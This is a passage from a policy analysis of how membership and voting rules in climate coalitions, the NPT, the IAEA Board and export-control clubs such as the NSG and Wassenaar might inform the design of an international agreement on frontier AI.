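The model leaves out much of what makes agreements hard. Regions decide once, keep all their promises and act as single players, including the "rest of the world". Finus advises drawing only qualitative conclusions from such simulations, though the ranking of admission rules also held in a second climate model. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, a laboratory test of the theory behind these simulations, had similarly discouraging results. Only a few players joined when the rules required members to act fully in their joint interest.

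### Whether AI safety has the same structure

Finus and Rundshagen (2009), in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, generalise the result to any problem in which outsiders benefit when others cooperate. Agreements on such problems are easier to sustain when members can refuse applicants, and easier still when more of the members must consent to an admission. AI safety is such a problem insofar as restraint in developing frontier AI also protects states that have not joined.

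In the climate model, none of the agreements that a vote makes stable includes the United States, the European Union or Japan. Even a small climate agreement achieves something, but an AI agreement with a similar gap in its membership would have very little reach, because minor developers would achieve almost nothing without the frontier states.

Rivalry also gives members a strong reason to want a rival developer inside the agreement, and little reason to vote against it, because outsiders could use the members' restraint to catch up. Members might instead refuse an applicant like region E, a state with no frontier companies that fears AI accidents and would press for much stricter limits on everybody else. Britain or Brazil could reasonably take that position. A veto for the frontier states would protect them from this pressure, but the limits would be weaker.

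A third frontier state, which could stay out without losing much, looks more like China in the climate model. In that model, China can make many emissions cuts cheaply but gains little from them. Better terms would help bring the third state in, but a different admission rule would not.

Finus suggests that clubs such as NATO and the European Union may be stable partly because they offer benefits that outsiders cannot share. The more such benefits an AI agreement offered, the less the climate result would apply to it.

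### Larger bodies decide less

New members also affect how easily a body takes decisions. Sommerer and Tallberg (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, counted the policies that the main intergovernmental bodies of 20 organisations adopted each year from 1980 to 2015. Organisations with more members adopted fewer policies, and so did those whose members had more diverse preferences. Admitting new members lowered an organisation's output over time.

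Diversity did more damage when decisions required unanimity, as one would expect, but size did more damage under majority voting, even though a larger membership means more vetoes under unanimity. The count of measures treats strict and weak ones alike, so a body could score well by adopting many diluted measures.

Formal rules only partly predict what members do. Governments in the Council of the European Union can adopt most laws by qualified majority but usually reach consensus anyway. *Coalition Building and Consensus in the Council of the European Union* explains this as a side effect of bargaining. Governments form coalitions large enough to block a proposal, and the compromises that satisfy those coalitions end up satisfying nearly everyone. In its simulations, raising the voting threshold enlarged the winning coalition, but adding members did not.

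In *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations*, Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin argue that members keep voting for enlargement, even if it makes agreement harder, because they misjudge applicants' positions. Their simulation places members and applicants on a scale from 1 to 100, which could represent how strict a state wants the rules to be. A member votes for an applicant if it believes that admission will move the body's median closer to its own position. Members judge applicants close to them on the scale fairly accurately and distant ones poorly.

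Without mistakes, no applicant would get in by majority vote. Suppose five members stand at 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, and the applicant is at 70. Admitting it would move the median from 50 to 55, so the members at 60 and 80 are in favour and the other three are against. But the member at 20 is far from the applicant and may mistake it for a state at 30. If so, that member votes yes, and the applicant is admitted by three votes to two and can vote on the next applicant.

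Gray and colleagues generated 100 founding memberships of 4 to 30 states and simulated each 300 times, with 150 applicants per run, under admission thresholds of 50%, 67% and 75%. Higher thresholds let in fewer states. The median moved furthest in bodies that started small and whose founders fell into separate clusters. Gray and colleagues did not test unanimity, under which every member on the wrong side of the median would have to make a mistake at the same time. They also assumed that members never learn from past mistakes.

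The real examples are trade bodies. Brazil and Argentina backed Venezuela's entry to Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, partly because they wanted its oil. A former Brazilian foreign minister later called it "a tremendous error" to let in Hugo Chávez, whom the members had expected to influence. Members of an AI agreement would find a new member's views even harder to predict, since a state's views on limits may change once its own companies reach the frontier. An agreement that began with the United States, China and a few of their partners would also have the kind of small, divided founding group in which the median moves furthest.

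### Whom members choose

In the simulations, members judge applicants by their likely effect on policy, but membership records suggest that friendly relations matter at least as much. Davis reports an analysis of more than 200 economic organisations in which states were significantly more likely to belong if they had alliances with the other members or voted like them at the UN. Trade ties also mattered, but political alignment predicted membership better than economic policy or the quality of government did. Allies joined faster than rivals and had to meet fewer conditions.

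These results may overstate the effect of alignment, because allies resemble one another in many other ways and years of shared membership may bring their UN votes closer together. But if alignment does matter this much, a vote on entry gives applicants less reason to reform than it did in the laboratory experiments. Players there could expect a group to accept them if they contributed more, but a government that tightened its AI laws might still be rejected for siding with the members' rivals. Davis adds that members should not expect much leverage over applicants that mainly want the status of belonging.

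Commercial motives play a part in accession to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a working party of existing members negotiates when and on what terms each applicant joins. Members choose whether to join a working party. Neumayer (2013), in *Strategic delaying and concessions extraction in accession negotiations*, argues that they do so to be able to delay an applicant or extract concessions from it. If so, members should be more likely to take part when trade with the applicant makes up a large share of their income or when they and the applicant export similar goods to the same markets, and less likely when they have a preferential trade agreement with the applicant. Neumayer tests these predictions on the composition of working parties since 1968.

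Taking part does not prove that a member meant to obstruct, since a country with a lot of trade at stake also has innocent reasons to attend. Still, by this argument, the members most likely to obstruct an applicant to an AI agreement would be those whose companies compete directly with the applicant's. For a new frontier state, those are the existing frontier states.

### Where the evidence clashes

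In both the laboratory and the simulations, stricter entry rules produce a smaller body, which can be more committed or more stable. The results differ on unanimity, which is the best admission rule in the climate model but stopped most of the larger groups of students from agreeing on anything. This is because regions in the model accept any arrangement that leaves them better off, while a fifth of the students rejected such arrangements when someone else was getting a free ride.

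Governments sometimes behave like those students. In 1997 the US Senate unanimously passed a resolution that made "meaningful" participation by developing countries a condition for ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, as Finus recalls. An AI agreement that bound American companies but not Chinese ones would meet the same objection, and so would the reverse. Requiring unanimity may therefore be tolerable for admitting a new state to a working agreement but very risky for launching one.

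It is hard to tell from statistics on existing bodies how much entry rules affect membership, because founders choose the rules with particular applicants in mind. For example, founders who expect friendly applicants might choose open accession, while founders who expect rivals might insist on consensus. If 80% of friendly applicants and 30% of rivals would get in under either rule, a comparison of the two kinds of body would show a gap of 50 percentage points that could be wrongly attributed to consensus.

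The bias can also run the other way. Founders who trust one another may adopt consensus because they expect to agree anyway. Their organization then admits new members smoothly, so consensus looks harmless. An AI agreement that copied the rule would apply it to the United States and China, which have much less reason to trust each other.

Decision rules have the same problem. Sommerer and Tallberg cite earlier research finding that states adopt more permissive voting rules to make large bodies workable. If so, majority voting is most common where agreement was already hardest, which may be why size seemed more harmful under majority rule. A fairer test would compare one applicant's bids to join several bodies with different admission rules at about the same time, since its record and enemies would be the same in each.

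## The nuclear treaty: open entry with a fixed top tier

India comes close to providing that test. In 1957 it took one of the seats that the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, reserves for technically advanced countries on its Board of Governors, and it has kept one ever since. Yet it has never joined the NPT, which governments negotiated a decade later. NPT members do not vote on applicants, but India could join only as a country without nuclear weapons, so it stays outside.

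### What the articles require

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reproduces in full, provides for open accession.

The same article divides the parties into two tiers by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Under Article I they promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help other states make them. All other parties promise in Article II not to make or acquire any, and in Article III they accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to civil nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but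 sets no deadline.

Article VIII makes this division very hard to change. If a third of the parties ask for it, the three governments that hold the treaty documents must call a conference on a proposed amendment. Approval requires a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's Board. The amendment takes effect only after the same combination of states ratifies it, and it binds only the parties that have ratified it.

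The Board has 35 members, including the five nuclear-weapon states and India, which is not a party to the treaty, so at most 34 governments can each block an amendment alone. The parties have never amended the treaty.

### Who joined, and on what terms

In 1968 the UN General Assembly commended the treaty to governments. According to the IAEA's record of the vote, four states voted against it and 21 abstained. The 25 included France, Brazil, Argentina, Saudi Arabia and Cuba. India, which abstained, is the only one of them that has still not joined.

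Open accession probably helped the treaty grow, because many late entrants had rivals among the existing parties who could have blocked them under a consensus rule. South Korea, a party since 1975, could not stop North Korea from acceding in 1985. China and France had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, so when they acceded in 1992 they entered the top tier, kept their weapons and needed nobody's permission. Kumar notes in a study of India's decision to reject the treaty that China qualified despite taking no part in the negotiations.

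States that later acquired nuclear weapons had to give them up to join. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined in July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on their territory at independence, joined on the same terms and sent the warheads to Russia.

Easy entry also let North Korea join before it had accepted inspections. Article III gives a newcomer 18 months from the start of negotiations to bring its inspection agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Requiring an inspection agreement before entry would have kept it outside until inspectors had access. An AI agreement with open accession could set the same condition without requiring members to vote on applicants.

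Among UN members, only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the treaty, and South Sudan has no nuclear programme. If North Korea counts as outside, the treaty covers five of the nine nuclear-armed states, but those five had about 96% of the world's warheads in 2025.

### Why the date keeps India, Pakistan and Israel out

Any of the three could join at any time, but it would have to give up its weapons and open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. Outlook India explains that the 1967 cutoff date prevents them from joining as nuclear-weapon states without an amendment. China, which has a border dispute with India, could veto that amendment, but Pakistan could not because it is not a party to the treaty.

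Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, attacked the arrangement in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), after India's nuclear tests of May 1998. He objected that the parties had made the treaty permanent in 1995, which left nuclear weapons with five countries that were modernising them. A related criticism is that the treaty treats the great powers of 1967 as permanent and gives rising powers no way to join them.

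Defenders of the fixed date reply that a movable one would reward testing. The cut-off had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no government could qualify by hurrying a test, though some might otherwise have tried. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes Australian atomic energy officials who believed they could build a weapon "on short notice", and a prime minister reluctant to give up the option for 25 years. West Germany hesitated too. If any state that exploded a device could have joined the top tier, both countries would have had a reason to test.

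The same argument came up in 1998, after India and then Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation* warned that if the world did not resist the two countries' decisions, others might come to see nuclear weapons as a legitimate route to prestige. The Carnegie Endowment (1998) applied the point to the UN, arguing that no nation should be able to "shoot its way" onto the Security Council. That June, the Council unanimously declared that neither country could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

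Few states have built nuclear weapons since 1970, but it is hard to say how much the cutoff date contributed, because alliances, cost and inspections also discouraged them. It is also unclear whether a later date would have brought India in. *NPT@50*, published by the New Delhi defence research institute IDSA, discusses Indian government documents showing that officials decided to reject the treaty before the United States and the Soviet Union tabled their joint draft in March 1968, partly to keep the option of building weapons. Because India did not test a device until 1974, only a definition that allowed future tests would have suited it in 1968, and that would have defeated the treaty's purpose.

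### Consensus after entry

Under Article VIII the parties can meet every five years to review the treaty, but the article does not specify how they should make decisions at these meetings. Consensus is their practice rather than a treaty requirement, and a UN briefing for the 2026 conference describes them as having "consistently sought" it for their outcome documents. The conferences' rules of procedure permit a two-thirds vote once efforts at consensus have failed, but the parties have never adopted a final document that way.

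The treaty's parties last agreed on a substantive document at a review conference in 2010. Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the three conferences since then has deadlocked over a single regional issue.

| Conference | Issue | Who objected |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | United States, Britain and Canada |
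| 2022 | References to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces had occupied | Russia |
| 2026 | Paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme | Iran |

Israel opposed the 2015 plan, and its interests prevailed although it was not a party to the treaty and had no vote.

The 2026 conference lasted four weeks, and its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first with the last. By the fourth draft, negotiators had removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first and a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. They had also dropped a reference to North Korea's programme and cut a long passage on Iran to one paragraph, which said that Iran could never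 "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. That paragraph was in brackets because delegations still disagreed on it.

The diluted document still did not lead to agreement, and Viet never put it up for adoption. The United States then proposed adopting seven paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, but Russia, China and Iran opposed it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

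Observers disagree about who caused the failure. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points to the references to Iran that the United States insisted on including. Both accounts can be right, because under consensus a state that insists on a sentence can block a document, as can a state that rejects it. Chatham House suspects that another dispute might have caused the conference to fail if the one over Iran had not.

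Goodman proposes keeping regional disputes from dominating the conferences, which would leave the consensus rule unchanged. That would be difficult when the dispute is about whether a party has broken the treaty, because consensus lets that party veto what the others say about it. The IAEA's Board avoids this problem because it can decide by majority. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

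Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The treaty's obligations are still in force, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed after the conference. But the parties have lost a way to agree on new commitments, and they will not hold another review conference until 2031.

The parties managed better in 1995, when they had to decide whether to extend the treaty beyond its initial 25-year term. Article X required only a majority for that decision, and the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, since everyone knew a majority was in favour. The same conference tried to agree by consensus on a review of how well the parties had kept their promises, and failed.

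### The IAEA's movable tier

Under its statute, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016), the IAEA admits a state only if the Board and the General Conference both find that state "able and willing" to carry out its obligations. Members do not have to give up nuclear weapons, so India, Pakistan and Israel all belong.

The top tier is on the Board. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". For any of eight regions with no member among the ten, it also designates that region's most advanced member. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) in *Governing dual-use technologies*, this fills 13 seats in practice, and the General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms.

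The designated group has changed as countries' programmes have developed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces its history through the IAEA's archives. On the first Board, the top five places went to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, and regional places went to India, Japan, Brazil, South Africa and Australia. By 1973 West Germany and Italy had joined the group.

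China's entry in 1984 was the clearest success. It was plainly among the most advanced members, but there were only nine general places at the time, so designating it would have pushed another member out. The Board agreed to add a tenth "unanimously and even without any discussion". China took its seat at once, although the amendment adding the place did not take effect until 1990.

By then, developing countries had been asking for more elected seats for seven years, and they are still waiting. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43. Two-thirds of all IAEA members must accept it, so the number required can rise as states join. That number grew from 96 in 2007 to 120 by 2025, when 68 states had accepted. The share of members with a seat on the Board has fallen from 38% in 1957 to about 19%. Adding one seat for a major power took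 little from the incumbents, whereas the larger reform would change the balance between regions.

The capability test is also less objective than it looks. The sitting Board applies it, and in 1969 the United States acknowledged that the Board already had 11 de facto permanent members. More recently, Iran has complained that the group perpetuates itself. In 1977, because of apartheid, the Board replaced South Africa with Egypt as Africa's most advanced member, although South Africa had the more advanced programme and was secretly working on a bomb.

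Egypt argued in 1956 that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it, but members never agreed on how to measure superiority. In 1982 Spain proposed ranking states by nuclear generating capacity, using figures the agency had verified, and letting the number of seats grow with the membership. Other members did not take up the proposal. In 1988 a working group tried six formulas, using factors that included population, research capability and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor was enough. A later group of experts largely agreed on a list of criteria but not on how to weight them.

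The IAEA admits members by majority, but to stand for election to its Board, a member also has to belong to a regional group, and no group is obliged to accept anyone. In 2023, 17 members belonged to none. One was Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, which had been trying to join a group for about 30 years. In 2025 it announced that it would run against the Philippines for a seat belonging to the Far East group. After intense negotiations, the group let it in under a procedure in which a single objection would have blocked it.

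### A date or a capability test for frontier states

An AI agreement that treated frontier states differently would have to define them, and the nuclear cases suggest that the right definition depends on what the status grants. The NPT lets nuclear-weapon states keep weapons that everyone else must renounce. That gives governments a strong reason to race for the status, so it makes sense to define it by a cutoff date that has already passed. A designated seat on the IAEA's Board grants a vote but no permission to build anything, so extending it to a newcomer is much less dangerous.

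If an AI agreement allowed frontier states to train models that it forbade to others, it would face the NPT's problem and could adopt the NPT's solution of a fixed cut-off date. But a nuclear explosion happens once and is hard to dispute, while the AI frontier keeps moving. A list drawn up at the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would probably have included the United States and left out China. Like India under the NPT, any state that caught up after the cut-off would have to choose between giving up its most capable systems and staying outside. If amendments followed the NPT's rule, each state already on the list could block a change of date, even if it had since fallen far behind. A single limit for all members would avoid the problem, since there would be no exemption to race for.

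The case for a capability test is stronger for votes. The IAEA's test brought China into the leading group in the year it joined, which no cutoff date could have done for a late developer. An AI agreement could use a ranking or a threshold. With a ranking of, say, the top three states, each newcomer would displace an incumbent, a problem the IAEA avoided by adding a seat for China. A threshold lets in any number of states, but it has to rise as computers improve. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many regulators use a threshold of 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and that regulators intend to raise it so that it covers only a few systems.

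Either version would need a published measure and somebody other than the incumbents to apply it. Otherwise, the founders could do to a rival what the Board did to South Africa. If frontier status brought inspections of large data centres as well as a vote, some states would understate their computing power to avoid it, so the agreement could not rely on figures that states report themselves.

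## The export-control clubs: one objection is enough

India's attempts in the 2010s to join the four main export-control clubs come even closer to a controlled test. All four admit members by consensus, and the United States backed India throughout. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the only one of the four that includes China, has not yet decided on India's application.

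### How the clubs work

Each club keeps a list of sensitive goods and technologies and guidelines on when to refuse to export them. Members write these into their own law and decide on each export licence themselves. According to the NSG's description of itself, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the guidelines are not legally binding and the group does not decide on licences collectively. A member that refuses to export a dual-use item notifies the others, who are supposed to consult it before approving such a sale.

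A member can therefore sell what the others would withhold. In 2018 the Dutch company ASML received a Chinese order for an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which chipmakers use to produce the most advanced chips. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, but no other member could veto the sale. The American government instead reportedly lobbied the Netherlands to refuse a licence, according to the South China Morning Post's *Will China join or kill this 30-year-old weapon control club?* (2026).

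The members need consensus to change the lists as well as to admit a state. Wassenaar holds one decision-making meeting a year, and adding a technology to its list can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS also notes that Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member. Expelling one would need the agreement of all 42, including the state concerned.

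| Club | Russia | China | Is NPT membership a condition of entry? | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSG (1975) | Member | Member since 2004 | One factor among others | Applied in 2016, no decision |
| Australia Group (1985) | Not a member | Not a member | No | Joined in 2018 |
| MTCR (1987) | Member since 1995 | Not a member, applied in 2004 | No | Joined in 2016 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Member | Not a member | No | Joined in 2017 |

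The clubs grew for decades but have almost stopped growing. Wassenaar began with 33 states and admitted Mexico as its 41st (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2012). India is the only state to have joined since. The NSG grew from seven founders to 48 members, but *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs, 2024) reports that it had made no decision on a new member since 2018. The slowdown is partly natural, because most states that make the listed goods and want to join are already members.

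### An exemption instead of a seat

Seven governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975 because India had tested a nuclear device the year before, made with the help of a Canadian reactor and American heavy water. In 1992 the members agreed to supply reactors and fuel to countries other than the five nuclear-weapon states only if those countries opened all their nuclear activities to IAEA inspection. India, which keeps its weapons programme closed to inspectors, did not qualify.

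In 2005 the United States decided that it wanted to trade with India anyway, which required an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Hibbs (2017), in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, recounts that American officials first considered making India meet criteria for the exemption. The United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell reactors to India, then insisted on a one-off exception without criteria. The group, which then had 45 members, adopted it by consensus on 6 September 2008. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that deplored the decision, accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had openly opposed it.

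*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) cites steps India had volunteered, including a continued moratorium on nuclear tests and a commitment to follow the group's guidelines. India thus became something like an adherent and received a large trade benefit in return. It has since signed nuclear cooperation agreements with at least ten of the group's members.

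The exemption was easier to obtain than membership because it gave India no say over the rules. In *Club Rules*, Hibbs (2016) infers that most members considered it a less serious step for that reason. But the exemption also weakened the members' bargaining position. Hibbs doubts that membership would add much to India's access to fuel or reactors. The members could withdraw the exemption only by consensus, so any one member friendly to India could keep it in place. In the bargaining model described earlier, an applicant that gains little from joining has little reason to reform.

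### Seoul, June 2016

India applied for membership in May 2016, and Pakistan followed within days, with China's encouragement. On 3 June John Kerry, the American secretary of state, wrote to governments he thought were sceptical and asked them to "agree not to block consensus on Indian admission". He needed them only to refrain from objecting. *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* (Kimball 2016) reports that four days later China's ambassador in Vienna objected to any formal discussion of the applications. When the members met in Seoul later that month, they agreed only to keep discussing how states outside the NPT might take part.

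Accounts differ on how many governments objected. India's foreign ministry complained of "procedural hurdles" raised by "one country". *India fails to get NSG membership* (2016), a Times of India article republished by The Express Tribune, reported that 47 of the 48 members supported India. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, cited a diplomatic source who named seven opponents: China, Russia, Brazil, Austria, New Zealand, Ireland and Turkey. Kimball, however, lists Russia among India's supporters. Dawn also quoted an estimate by Hibbs that about a quarter of the members, roughly twelve, had raised issues.

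Since the members never voted, there is no official count. Kimball's sources described governments that publicly supported India and then joined China in asking for more consultations, so the same government could be counted on both sides. The Indian and Pakistani press also had opposite reasons to exaggerate, as India wanted China to look isolated and Pakistan did not.

The choice of count would not have mattered if a two-thirds majority, 32 of the 48 members, had been enough to admit India. Even if all twelve members in Hibbs's estimate had voted against it, the other 36 could have admitted it, provided they all voted in favour. Some of them might not have. A government that can count on China to object has no need to reveal its own doubts, but a vote would have forced it to.

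### How much of this was China?

India applied to all four clubs with the same sponsor and under the same admission rule, and it failed only at the NSG, the one club where China had a seat. China's veto may explain the difference, but so may the factors that NSG members agreed in 2001 to consider when a state applies. These include compliance with the NPT, which the other clubs do not require.

NPT membership was never strictly required. Hibbs notes that the 2001 text describes it as one factor "among others", and that France belonged to the group for 17 years before it joined the treaty. But the factor gave governments that had no quarrel with India a reason to hesitate. India could not join the treaty and keep its weapons, and one member's representative told Kimball that admitting India would force the group to reconsider what counts as a nuclear-weapon state.

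Wassenaar's membership helps distinguish between the two explanations. Dawn named six countries besides China as opponents. All except Brazil belong to Wassenaar, and none of those five stopped India from joining it eighteen months later. If Dawn's list is right, these governments accepted India as a partner in export control but objected to a state outside the NPT helping to run a nuclear body, or at least to admitting one before the group had settled its criteria. Michael Krepon, writing for the Stimson Center, observed that China dislikes standing alone and that the call for criteria won it the support it wanted.

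Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had pressed the point longest. They have small nuclear industries and no nuclear power stations, and Hibbs describes them as principled critics who regard the NPT as the foundation of the system. Major suppliers thought the group could not work in the long run unless it included every state with nuclear weapons and sensitive technology. The NSG had admitted many states with little nuclear trade, including every member of the European Union, and these states later had a veto over the entry of a state with a great deal of it. It would be unfair to call the small states' position capture, since they were defending the group's purpose as they understood it. An AI agreement that admitted dozens of governments before a third frontier state applied could face the same disagreement.

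China's motives went beyond the treaty. By 2015, according to Hibbs, it had told other members that it would not support India's membership while the United States kept China out of the MTCR. Washington refused this trade because of alleged Chinese missile-related exports to North Korea and Pakistan. Some participants also thought China feared that membership would strengthen India's claim to a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

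China's objection was enough by itself to keep India out, but it was not the only one in June 2016. Hibbs thought in 2017 that American pressure might have overcome nearly all the other resistance by the end of 2016, much as it had in 2008. If so, China alone kept India out from then on. By 2024, however, he reported that a significant number of members did not favour admitting either India or Pakistan.

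Nobody has resolved the deadlock since. Members feared that whichever of India and Pakistan joined first would veto the other. Rafael Grossi, a former chairman of the group, got India to agree in principle not to block Pakistan. In the voting model of Barberà and colleagues, such a promise fails because a newcomer has no reason to keep it once it has a vote. Members could have barred India from voting on Pakistan's application, but that would have breached the consensus rule on a very important decision. One government objected to Grossi's plan on procedural grounds, and others suspected that the plan favoured India.

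India was still collecting endorsements in June 2026, when Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership (New Kerala, 2026). Jordan and Namibia have also applied. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), which summarised the group's work since 2022 for the NPT review conference, covered changes to the control lists, a workshop with industry and a seminar for African states, but not new members.

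Some members have doubts about India's conduct in the clubs it did join. An official from an NSG government told Hibbs that India "has been difficult" in those clubs, but confidentiality rules prevented the official from giving details. Soon after India joined the MTCR, it agreed to produce a long-range cruise missile with Russia, and Western members that had supported its entry criticised the project.

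### A member that turns hostile

Consensus can keep out a state that most members want, as in India's case, but it does little to protect members from a state that is already inside. Russia helped found Wassenaar in 1996, when Western governments were trying to draw it into their institutions. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its seats in Wassenaar, the MTCR and the NSG to veto additions to their control lists, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

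The vetoes are selective. Russia has concentrated them on technologies that matter to its armed forces, and Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. But in December 2025 Wassenaar's members updated their entries on lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The NSG agreed on list changes in 2023, 2024 and 2025 despite Russia's presence.

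The issue brief *Export Controls Beyond Security* adds that Russia has reportedly used the clubs' information-sharing to collect intelligence. Voting rules cannot prevent this. Members of an AI agreement would face the same risk if they shared details of dangerous capabilities or weaknesses in their safeguards and one of them became an enemy.

Russia also appears to have blocked new members from joining Wassenaar. Montenegro, which joined NATO in 2017, began its application about ten years ago and says it meets all the formal conditions. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a republished Radio Free Europe report, quotes a document in which Montenegro's government accuses Russia of "obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time". The European Commission has said that one participating country, which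 it did not name, is also blocking Albania.

Russia did not respond to Radio Free Europe's questions, so the case against it rests on the applicant's word. Russian opposition is also not the whole explanation. According to the military analyst Aleksandar Radić, Serbia is waiting too, although it has much warmer relations with Moscow. Either other members object to Serbia or the whole process has stalled. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) reported that its members had reviewed the progress of current applications, and its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reported the same in nearly the same words.

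Montenegro's exclusion does the club little harm, because Montenegro already applies the club's control lists and exports few of the goods on them. It mainly hurts Montenegro, since the European Commission expects candidates for EU membership, including Montenegro, to join.

### Going round the veto

Western governments considered expelling Russia, replacing Wassenaar or acting outside it. Expulsion would need Russia's consent. If the other members tried to force Russia out, some might leave too, which CSIS calls a "minus several" outcome. Replacing Wassenaar would be slow. Many countries' laws refer to its lists, and Wolf and Weinstein, who argue for new arrangements among allies, concede that a new regime may take many years to create.

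That left plurilateral action by the willing members. They had a precedent in the controls that the United States and more than 30 other countries imposed on exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine. *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the United Kingdom Parliament Committees* explains that those controls went further than the clubs' usual practice of leaving each licence to national discretion, because the allies agreed on a common policy of refusing licences.

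The 2024 dates in the table below come from CSIS. The sources for the EU are ChemRadar (2025), WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) and AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2024 | France controls exports of quantum computing and advanced semiconductor technology |
| 11 March 2024 | Britain adds quantum, semiconductor and additive manufacturing (3D printing) items |
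| 19 June 2024 | Canada adds quantum computing and advanced semiconductors |
| 6 September 2024 | The United States extends its controls and creates a licence exception for countries with equivalent ones |
| 7–8 September 2024 | The Netherlands extends its controls on chipmaking equipment; Japan extends its controls on semiconductors and quantum computing |
| 23 May 2025 | EU member states unanimously endorse new control commitments |
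| 8 September 2025 | The European Commission adds items that Russia had blocked to the EU's common list |
| 20 November 2026 | The next annual update of the EU list takes effect |

The American licence exception works like a small club without an admission vote. If a country adopts equivalent controls on a listed technology, American companies can export it there without a licence for each sale. In late 2024 eleven countries qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies covered. The American government alone decided whose controls were equivalent, so no other participant could block a newcomer.

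The EU's members sit in Wassenaar individually, and the Commission maintained that, except for surveillance technology, it had no power to impose uniform controls that the clubs had not agreed on. It got round this by relying on commitments that EU governments had made as Wassenaar members. The European Commission (2025) explained that it could list items that Wassenaar had not yet added to its own list. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that this was the first time the EU list had included items the clubs had not agreed on. These items, numbered in a new "500" series, include quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips.

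The Commission repeated the method a year later, making what had seemed an emergency measure part of the annual update. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists equipment for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography among the additions.

The workaround leaves gaps. According to WorldECR, more than half of the EU's members also keep national controls, so an exporter can move goods to a member state without a matching control and ship them out from there. But EU law lets governments apply one another's national lists, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes the official compilation that helps them do it. The gap is wider outside the EU. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have controls similar to Wassenaar's, but a country that only copies the Wassenaar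 list will not control the items Russia has kept off it.

Plurilateral action has worked tolerably well here because Russia does not lead in any of the blocked technologies, and the countries that make the best lithography machines and chip designs were all willing to act. If the objector were a frontier state, the others could still adopt matching rules, but the rules would not cover the objector's companies. An AI agreement could bypass a minor member's veto and lose little reach, while a veto by the United States or China would leave a large share of frontier development uncovered.

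### Following the rules without a vote

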